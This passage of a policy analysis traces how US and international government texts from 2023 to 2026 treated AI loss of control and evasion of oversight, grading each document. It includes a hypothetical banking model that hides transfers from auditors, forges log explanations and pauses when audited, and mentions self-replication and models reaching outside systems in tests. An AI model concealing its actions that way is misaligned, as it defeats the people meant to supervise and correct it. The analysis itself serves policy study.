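The British government presented the plan as a breakthrough. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and gave weapons and evasion of oversight as examples. Computer Weekly reported in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* that the countries were setting "red lines". The ministers wrote more modestly that they "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", which does not commit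 them to adopting any thresholds.

Government thresholds would also have worked differently from the companies'. British Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan said that companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the levels at which risks become severe. Companies had promised to stop if they crossed their own thresholds, but governments did not say what they would do if a model crossed theirs.

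The closing plan is also narrower than paragraph 1.4, which covers propensity as well as capability. The plan refers only to capabilities, so governments could have carried it out in full without deciding when a model's tendencies become dangerous. Even so, it gave the United States a concrete task on loss of control, with a deadline, which the Bletchley Declaration had not done. The deadline passed, and the Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds.

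### The American institute and its network

The clearest American initiative in Seoul concerned AI safety institutes. As the summit opened, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision for the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and announced that its counterparts in other countries would form a global network. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises the vision in two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The institute's goals were to advance AI safety science, spread good practice, and support organisations working on AI safety.

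The announcement mentions no specific danger, such as misuse or loss of control, so it stays at (d). Its list of obstacles is more informative and includes a lack of standardised metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods. Both would also have been obstacles to setting the promised thresholds. AISI's agenda was compatible with work on evasion of oversight, but the announcement did not commit the institute to it.

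Raimondo's network grew out of the ambition in the leaders' Statement of Intent. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) credited the United States with spearheading it, and argued that membership would let Washington shape safety practices that mostly affect American companies. Membership would also put American officials in the same network as the EU AI Office, which was responsible for developing codes of practice for frontier developers. On this view, the United States had a commercial reason to lead the network regardless of its position on loss of control.

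The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The United States was the network's first chair. The members were the EU and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but did not join, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

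The meeting had three topics, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*: synthetic content such as deepfakes, model testing, and risk assessment. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text, and its performance in several languages. The test was a pilot to find out how small differences in method affect results, so the absence of tests for deception or replication is weak evidence of the network's long-term priorities.

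The members also agreed on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which calls for assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. It does not mention AI agents or loss of control, or use the words "propensity", "misalignment" or "oversight". The closest it comes is a recommendation to monitor models after release for flaws, misuse and "interaction with other deployed systems". Of the dangers on the scale, it again names only misuse, so its grade is (c).

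All ten members had endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which has an explicit paragraph on evasion. Their joint statement refers to the Bletchley Declaration, the Statement of Intent and the companies' commitments, but not to the Ministerial Statement. This looks like a step back, but it would be unfair to blame the United States in particular, because the European Commission reported that the EU AI Office had coordinated the joint statement with the United Kingdom. The joint statement is also about how to assess risks and is not meant to list them.

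The American documents from that week are better evidence of American priorities. In its fact sheet, the US government announced a new taskforce under AISI, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It would cover nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, partly to prevent adversaries from "misusing American innovation". The fact sheet does not mention evasion of oversight.

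Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was the one who raised loss of control in San Francisco. TIME reported that he called it a serious concern during a panel discussion, alongside bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Raimondo asked participants to remember two principles: not to release models that would endanger people, and to make sure that AI serves people, "not the other way around". The second principle concerns who is in charge, but it could as easily be about jobs or keeping technology humane, and it is much less specific than what her government had endorsed in Seoul six months earlier.

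## How US policy defined advanced AI risk, 2023 to 2024

The Biden administration included loss of control in its domestic definition of dangerous AI before the first of the summits. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, has a clause describing models that could evade human control by deception. Over the next fifteen months, the agencies that carried out the order kept quoting that clause, but nearly all of their practical guidance was about misuse.

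### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The order's main category is the "dual-use foundation model". The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets several conditions, all of which a model must meet. Its developers must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which a model learns from raw data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

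- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards meant to keep users from its dangerous abilities. Paul Scharre, an executive at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explained why in notes CNAS published in 2023. Companies often train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can retrain a model can remove those refusals cheaply, sometimes for a few hundred dollars.

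The word "permitting" in the evasion clause leaves some doubt about whether a model hides its own actions from its supervisors or helps a person hide theirs. The first reading is more natural, because "human control" suggests that something other than a human is escaping it. On that reading, the definition reaches (a) on the scale, a failure of control that starts in the system, but not (b), because it does not refer to misalignment.

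The definition covers only capability. Ministers added propensity in Seoul almost seven months later. Biden wrote in his opening paragraphs that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it and the data it is built on, a view that hardly allows for a system with troubling tendencies of its own.

### A model that qualifies through deception alone

A hypothetical case shows what the evasion clause adds. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on general text, after removing material on chemistry, biology and hacking, and sells it to banks to run payments and reconcile accounts. Testers find that it gives a novice no useful help with a pathogen and cannot find flaws in software, so it falls outside the examples on weapons and cyberattacks.

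The testers then ask the model to move money without the bank's auditors noticing. It splits the transfers into unremarkable amounts, writes plausible false explanations in the log, and stops whenever it detects an audit. The auditors miss most of the transfers. If many large banks relied on this model, its ability to hide what it does could seriously threaten the national economy, and the evasion clause alone would qualify it as a dual-use foundation model.

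This test measured the model's capability, not its propensity. A dishonest employee could exploit the same skill, which would be misuse. The model might also use it to conceal its own errors from the bank, and if staff could no longer detect or correct what it was doing, loss of control would have begun. The definition covers the skill in both cases, but they need different remedies. Restricting access to the model can deal with the employee, but it does not stop the model from concealing its errors from authorised staff.

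### What companies had to report

Under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or intended to. The companies would have to describe their training plans, their measures to protect model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

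Nobody can know what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it, so the order used computing power as a temporary substitute. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied above these levels:

| What the company had | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model trained on general data | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
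| A computing cluster in a single data centre, with very fast internal links | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach the general training limit in about twelve days and the biological limit in about seventeen minutes. The biological limit is much lower because of worry about weapons. The order sets no similar lower limit for evasion of control, so if the invented payments model had taken 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer would not have had to report it under these interim rules.

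The temporary rules on red-team results include one item related to loss of control. Companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Ministers in Seoul later listed self-replication among the ways of evading oversight. In July 2023, leading AI companies had already pledged to the White House that their testing would consider whether models could copy themselves.

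This duty covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a developer that never tested for self-replication had no such results to report. The list was to expire once the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on red-teaming. Companies would then report results based on that guidance, so whether self-replication stayed in the reports depended on what NIST wrote.

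The order's other instructions to agencies on safety and security mostly concerned misuse. Biden asked NIST for ways to evaluate harmful capabilities "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity", and the Energy Department for tools to detect nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. Neither instruction mentions evasion of control.

### NIST's twelve risks

The order also told NIST to produce a companion for generative AI to its existing risk management framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The result, known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published in July 2024. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

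- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, meaning how people relate to AI systems
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

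None of the risks NIST lists covers loss of control. The nearest are information security, which concerns attackers who use AI or attack it, and human-AI configuration, which concerns people who trust a system too much, distrust it without reason or become emotionally attached to it. NIST discusses deception under confabulation, noting that a model might falsely claim to be human, but treats this as false output that misleads users, not as a way of escaping supervision. The list names only one of the dangers on the reading scale, misuse, so it scores (c).

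In an April 2024 draft, the category on human-AI configuration included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", according to law firm Sheppard Mullin's summary, *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024). That put the draft at (b), a higher score than the final version, in which NIST removed both phrases from the category's definition.

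NIST probably did so because it limited the final text to risks with an existing base of empirical evidence. This excluded "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". NIST added that later updates might include more risks.

The rule is reasonable, but NIST did not apply it evenly. Its section on CBRN weapons begins with what generative AI may enable "in the future" and reports research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. NIST still listed the risk, which was sensible because the consequences could be enormous. The same reasoning would have justified an entry on misalignment, for which there was also some evidence by then in mild forms, such as chatbots telling users what they want to hear.

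In a footnote to the profile, NIST quoted the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stopped at "wide range of contexts", before the part about serious risks. This left out the evasion clause, along with the weapons and cyberattack risks that NIST covered elsewhere.

The omission mattered more than the profile's voluntary status suggests. Sheppard Mullin noted that proposed state legislation would give companies a legal defence if they followed a recognised risk framework, and that NIST's was among the most frequently cited. A company might therefore qualify for that defence without assessing whether its model could evade its staff's control.

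### AISI's draft guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2024) came out in the same month as NIST's profile. It was a draft for public comment, written partly to meet the order's demand for guidance on red-teaming. Guidance of this kind could therefore eventually replace the temporary reporting list, which included an item on self-replication.

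AISI quoted the order's definition in full, including the clause on evading human control, in both a footnote and the glossary. Its own account of the dangers instead listed ways that people could misuse a model: to develop weapons, to attack computers, to "aid deception and obfuscation", and to generate sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. The order had described the evasion of human control through deception, but AISI dropped the reference to control and treated deception as something a malicious person could use a model for.

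The method AISI recommended rests on the same assumption. AISI advised developers to write "threat profiles", each naming a dangerous capability, an actor who might use it, and the malicious task the actor might carry out. Developers should then estimate how much the model would help that actor, decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and test whether a well-resourced red team can get past the safeguards. This works well when the threat is a criminal who wants to break into hospital computers, but it doesn't fit a model that deceives its own developers, because there is no outside actor to name.

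Many of the safeguards AISI suggested, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use and limiting access, restrict what users can do with a model. They would do little about a model that misleads the staff responsible for it. Some of the advice would still help, such as measuring capabilities during development and halting work if the risks are too great, but AISI framed it around theft and abuse.

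An endnote in the institute's draft excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety". The draft scores (c). It repeats the order's words on evasion only to explain which models the guidance covers.

### The National Security Memorandum

The evasion risk came back, in a different form, in the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on 24 October. It made AISI the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two models before their release for the ability to:

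- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

The memorandum lists "system autonomy" as a risk to assess, separately from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AISI could add other risks that it identified.

A test of a model's autonomy is not necessarily a test for loss of control. A tester could give a model a harmful goal and measure how far it gets without further help, which would show how useful the model is to a criminal. The phrase "malicious behavior" fits that reading, since the malice would normally come from a person. But a system that can act harmfully for long periods without help also has much of what it would need to escape supervision, and the memorandum does not require a malicious user.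 Elsewhere in it, Biden acknowledged that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if systems lacked protections. The memorandum scores (c), though (a) is arguable. Unlike the order, its testing provisions do not mention deception or evasion of oversight.

The way Biden divided the work shows which risks had an established home in government.

| Risk | Who was responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
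| Cyberattacks | National Security Agency | Develop rapid classified tests within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests within 120 days; first evaluations of a frontier model within 180 days |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, Homeland Security Department and AISI | Agree a roadmap for classified tests within 210 days |
| System autonomy | AISI | Include in its voluntary, unclassified tests |

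AISI was also to run unclassified tests on cyber, chemical and biological risks, so each of those had at least two agencies assigned to it, while autonomy had only AISI. The memorandum required AISI to advise developers on five topics: measuring capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks; addressing societal risks such as harassment and impersonation; preventing malicious or improper use; checking whether safeguards work; and managing risk throughout a model's life. AISI could have discussed autonomy under the last two, but was not required to.

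The U.S. AI Safety Institute's revised guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which NIST (2025) dates to 15 January, cites the memorandum as one of its foundations. The introduction no longer lists deception as an example of misuse. New appendices give detailed guidance on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, and accidental harms remain outside the document's scope. A footnote still quotes in full the definition's clause on evading human control. The institute invited comments until 15 March, but President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which set that definition, on 20 January, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

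### Why misuse came first, and what critics said

Officials had defensible reasons for concentrating on misuse. NIST's insistence on evidence favoured risks that researchers could already measure. To test whether a language model helps people develop weapons, researchers can have experts compare the results people achieve with the model and with a search engine. In 2024 they had no equally familiar baseline for studying whether a model might one day evade its supervisors. Misuse was still difficult to measure, and AISI warned that testers struggle to imitate real attackers and that a model's score on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

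Existing agency mandates were probably just as important, although the only evidence for this in the memorandum is how it divides work among agencies. The Energy Department already handled nuclear secrets and the National Security Agency already dealt with cyber threats, so each could add AI to its existing work. No department had comparable experience with software that deceives the people in charge of it.

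Outside groups challenged this emphasis as soon as NIST released its draft profile. In *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that the twelve risks left out "takeover risk", the possibility that AI systems permanently escape human control and pursue goals of their own. It argued that a model able to write an essay could also write a strategic plan, and that cheap, fast AI agents would soon be common. The group also doubted that voluntary standards would be enough and wanted Congress to legislate.

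In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, suggested adding six risks, including accidents, loss of control, and persuasion and deception. They objected to the draft's category on human-AI configuration because it mixed people's aversion to automation with models' ability to deceive, which have different harms and remedies. They also noted that organisations use risk lists to assign "risk owners", the individuals accountable for managing each risk, so a category that mixes separate problems makes it less clear who is responsible.

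In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked for a separate category for misalignment, arguing that it needs its own measurements and precautions and can arise without any human interaction with the system. The institute conceded that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, but warned NIST not to assume that a risk is small just because it is hard to measure. It also recommended red-team exercises that treat the model as an adversary trying to defeat safety measures.

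NIST fixed the muddled category by removing misalignment from it, but did not give misalignment a category of its own. That left a gap between the two documents of July 2024. AISI excluded accidental harms from its misuse guidance and referred developers to other sources, including NIST's Generative AI Profile, for risks the guidance did not cover. But the profile's list had no category for a model that evades human control.

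## The Paris statement and the US refusal, February 2025

On 11 February 2025 the United States refused to sign the main statement of the Paris summit, after endorsing the main government texts at Bletchley and Seoul. The statement contains no language on loss of control, although Semafor's headline, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), presents the refusal as a rejection of AI safety. The statement scores (d) on the scale because it does not mention failures of control that start in the system, misalignment or misuse.

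### What the governments agreed

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which was much larger than its predecessors. CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with a cap of 100 people at Bletchley, and thought the size made consensus much harder to reach. The resulting statement is six paragraphs long, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it with the list of signatories.

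The governments set out six priorities: wider access to AI, AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. The measures to achieve them were modest. Nine countries launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories would study the job market.

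Safety comes up several times, but always in general terms. "Safe" appears only in strings of adjectives like the one above. "Questions of safety" opens a long list of subjects for "a global reflection", alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The only risks governments mentioned are those "to information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or misleading content. The statement would have reached (c), misuse only, if they had referred to people who spread such content deliberately. Even the general principle of human oversight, which they had included at Bletchley, is missing. Forms of the word "align" appear twice, but they refer to governance efforts and follow-up actions, not the behaviour of AI systems.

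In the fifth paragraph, governments "commend" the role of Bletchley and Seoul in international cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". As in the Seoul Declaration, noting a commitment stops short of approving it. The praise doesn't raise the grade either, since a reader would have to look up the texts from those summits to learn that they dealt with loss of control. Nothing came of the Seoul ministers' plan to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready for this summit.

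The Paris statement also left out the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley and which came out shortly before the summit. It referred instead to a scientific panel on AI planned at the United Nations.

### The leaked draft

These omissions were already in a draft dated 30 January 2025, which Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full the week before the summit. The draft's six paragraphs match the final version, including a typo in the passage on jobs ("though" for "through"), except that the draft has "XX" where the final text has "over 100" countries. The final version released by the French presidency's press service on 11 February also has footnotes that do not appear in Transformer's copy, including the one that limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

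Wording on control was already absent ten days after President Trump took office, so it was not removed in last-minute bargaining with Washington. Drafts from earlier in January might have contained some, but there is better evidence that the French organisers did not want any. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer. CSIS reported that some of the roughly 100 side events in Paris that week did focus on loss of human control.

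The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), a separate summit document, quotes a passage from the declaration that does not match the published version. In it, governments promise to protect "human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment" and to promote social justice. It does not mention control either. The passage presumably comes from an earlier draft, which would mean that negotiators had toned down the social language by 30 January.

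The new US administration had little time to influence the statement. About two weeks passed between the inauguration and 4 February, when the European Commission gave EU member states the final version. By 7 February the Council of the European Union was circulating the text for adoption with only "a minor update in the title". When Vice President JD Vance arrived in Paris, the United States could either sign the finished document or decline to sign.

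The Paris statement contained no sentence about loss of control, so the US refusal to sign it is not evidence that the administration rejected the risk its predecessor had recognised in Seoul. The refusal is not evidence that the administration accepted that risk either, and nobody knows whether it would have signed a text that included the Seoul wording.

### The reported reasons

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom, which also refused to sign, immediately explained its decision. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) also reported that the French presidency thought more countries might still join. The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. In Seoul, the United States had endorsed a ministerial statement with an explicit paragraph on evasion of oversight, which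 China did not endorse. The Paris statement had no such paragraph, and China signed it but the United States did not.

The best-sourced explanation is that the Americans disliked the language on multilateralism. The Financial Times reported this in *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, citing an official from a signatory country who was at the talks. The newspaper pointed to the last of the statement's six priorities, on international cooperation and governance. The official would know what American negotiators objected to in the room, but was anonymous, represented another government and may not have known how the White House made its decision.

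The evidence that the US objected to "inclusive and sustainable" AI is slightly weaker. The Times article *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reported that the Trump administration opposed this language and had pushed to remove it, but gave no source. The claim is more credible because Transformer had warned beforehand that the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability made an American signature unlikely. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing something like the draft would not be in the new administration's interests. If American officials asked for changes after 30 January, the French hosts did not make them.

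CSIS combined these explanations, writing that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the focus on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. It did not say who had reported this, so it may only be repeating the newspapers and adds little independent support.

Other accounts inferred the reasons for the US refusal from Vance's speech. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, explained the refusal by quoting the Vice President's complaints about regulation and censorship. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* suggested that some people might see the call for inclusive AI and international frameworks as a form of "ideological bias", which Vance had promised to keep out of American AI. These are sensible guesses, but Vance did not mention the statement in his speech. The law firm Pinsent Masons called the precise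 reasons unclear, but noted that parts of the statement ran against the administration's direction.

The promise to keep "addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" may also have been unwelcome to the US. At the summit, Vance attacked European rules on "so-called misinformation" as a threat to free speech. He thus regarded the only kind of risk named in the statement as an excuse for censorship. No report gives this as a reason for the refusal, so it is only a plausible one.

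None of these explanations involves loss of control. An administration that wanted to move on from AI safety might have resented the sentence praising Bletchley and Seoul, but there is no report that it did.

### Britain's different reasons

A British government spokesperson said Britain did not sign because, although it agreed with much of the declaration, the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address AI's challenge to national security (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain wanted more substance on governance, whereas the United States reportedly wanted less. The environment was not an obstacle for Britain, which signed separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

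Not everyone believed this account. A person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that it was vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. The Times wrote that Downing Street appeared to have sided with Washington. A spokesperson denied this, saying "This isn't about the US". Downing Street also said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a reprinted Guardian report.

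The British explanation does not mention loss of control either. "National security" suggests cyberattacks and weapons, and days after the summit Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But the government also said that developers had to build safety into AI from the start, and Technology Secretary Peter Kyle promised to go ahead with mandatory testing that would involve American companies. Refusing the Paris statement evidently did not rule out government work on AI safety.

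### Who went to Paris for the United States

Officials from the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) almost certainly did not attend the Paris summit. Four days before the refusal, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled the trips of officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including AISI representatives. It cited three unnamed people, two close to Washington's plans and one who had been briefed on the matter. Neither the institute nor the departments immediately commented.

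A spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said on the record that the office was sending Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser for AI, to the summit with Vance.

The administration may have withdrawn AISI staff simply because it wanted a small, political delegation, since it also withdrew Homeland Security officials. Severe-risk thresholds were off the agenda, so AISI staff would have had no official text on the subject to negotiate. But the decision could also have been a snub to safety research. AISI staff were the American officials best placed to discuss evaluations or severe-risk thresholds, and the United States had launched an international network of safety institutes less than three months earlier.

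### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes at the Grand Palais. After thanking his hosts, he said that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago", and that he had come to talk about opportunity instead. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) shows that he then made four points:

- The United States would keep its AI technology the "gold standard" worldwide and be the preferred partner of other countries and businesses.
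- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to remain free from ideological bias, and the government would not let American AI become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive without replacing them.

None of Vance's four main points concerns the behaviour of AI systems. He mentioned safety in passing, mostly as an obstacle. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned that the companies asking most insistently for regulation often already dominated the market, and said that when such a company asked for safety rules, leaders should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

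This is a serious argument, since a large company can absorb compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. But it concerns the motives of the people who ask for rules, and a company with selfish motives might still be right that models can deceive their supervisors. The argument also has little force against testing by the government.

The dangers from AI that Vance described came from people. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American technology from "theft and misuse". He closed with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones.

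In the terms that ministers had used in Seoul, a sabre has capabilities but no propensities, because it does nothing until someone picks it up. Comparing AI to a sabre therefore leaves out systems that evade their owners. An anecdote at the end of a speech is weak evidence of government doctrine, but this one fits everything else that Vance said about danger, so the speech scores (c).

Straight after the story, he said that choosing opportunity did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not say which concerns would remain, and loss of control could be among them. The BBC's summary, that he wanted leaders to put pro-growth policies ahead of safety, is fair if read as a statement about priorities.

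Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that Vance's speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. He was right about regulation, bias and misinformation, but the contrast on loss of control is smaller, because Harris had not mentioned it in London either. Both vice presidents described AI as dangerous when people misuse it. Harris treated extreme misuse as a reason for global action on safety, while Vance treated foreign misuse as a reason to guard American technology and avoid partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

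Harris had offered Biden's executive order as a model for other countries. Vance likewise pointed to Trump's new order on AI, which promised an action plan without "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", and invited other countries to follow that approach if it suited them. He also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage AI rather than strangle it. That slightly weakens the explanation that the Americans refused the statement because it was multilateral. They may have objected to the kind of cooperation the French had in mind.

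Some of what Vance wanted was in the statement anyway. The signatories hoped to make innovation thrive, prevent market concentration and improve working conditions. Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that Vance had championed competition and a voice for workers, "the very things regulation is needed for" (Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*).

### The Paris texts on work and weapons

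*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the United States and Britain had signed none of three summit statements, which covered AI in general, work and the military. That makes the American withdrawal sound broader than it was.

The text on work, the French labour ministry's pledge, is a promise by companies. They committed to six objectives, including consultation with workers' representatives, investment in training and the protection of workers' privacy, and agreed to measure their progress. The document ends with a space for the logos of companies and organisations. UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) counted more than 70 employers that signed. The US government's absence from a list of employers means very little. The pledge scores (c) because of half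 a line in which companies promised to protect workers from "the misuse of digital surveillance".

The military text, the Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems, was for governments. It concerns human control in the arms-control sense, so a government could sign it without having a view on systems that escape their operators. According to HCSS, only 26 states signed, most of them European. That left out most of the governments that had signed the main Paris statement, so the American absence was unremarkable. Washington also had its own political declaration on military AI, which it had been asking other countries to join. A year later, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the United States again stayed out of a joint declaration. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries present had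 signed.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the speech welcomed its break with precaution. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, called it a "full-throated rejection" of risk-averse European regulation and argued that the earlier summits had been "pessimistic and foreboding". Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of machine learning, said it was the most forceful speech on the opportunities of AI that she had heard from a head of state in more than a decade. DeepLearning.AI's article welcomed the shift by governments at the summit from "unrealistic risks" to practical ones.

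R Street also thought Vance's speech showed that the US government wanted "no part" of efforts to slow or pause AI development. That is a fair inference from what he said about restrictions, but opposing a pause does not mean denying the risk of loss of control. The ministers in Seoul had called evasion of oversight a potentially severe risk without proposing a pause.

Some critics faulted the two governments for refusing to sign the statement. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Tennison found the American refusal unsurprising, given how the administration treated words like "inclusive".

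Safety advocates were at least as angry about the statement itself. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and complained that it ignored the danger from superintelligent systems. Another expert, whom Transformer did not name, wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for the possibility of human-level AI within a few years. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, faulted the final version for failing to build on the safety commitments of previous summits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" to prepare for safety threats and economic disruption, and to make sure democracies controlled the technology.

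The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, went further and urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. The institute and the Trump administration wanted the same outcome for nearly opposite reasons. A government very worried about loss of control could also have refused to sign.

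## How US policy defined advanced AI risk from 2025

Three weeks before the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, President Trump revoked the executive order that had listed evasion of human control as one sign of a dangerous AI model. For the next twenty months, his administration's texts either named no danger on the reading scale or focused on misuse. That changed in September 2026, after models from three American companies had reached outside systems during tests.

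| Date | Text | Dangers named | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | None | (d) |
| 3 June 2025 | Commerce Department's list of tasks for CAISI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors in foreign models | (c) |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Cyberattacks, weapons, foreign models | (c) |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None | (d) |
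| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattacks, theft of American technology | (c) |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Misalignment, unintended hacking by models, cyber, biological and chemical threats | (a) and (b) |

### The revocation and the January 2025 order

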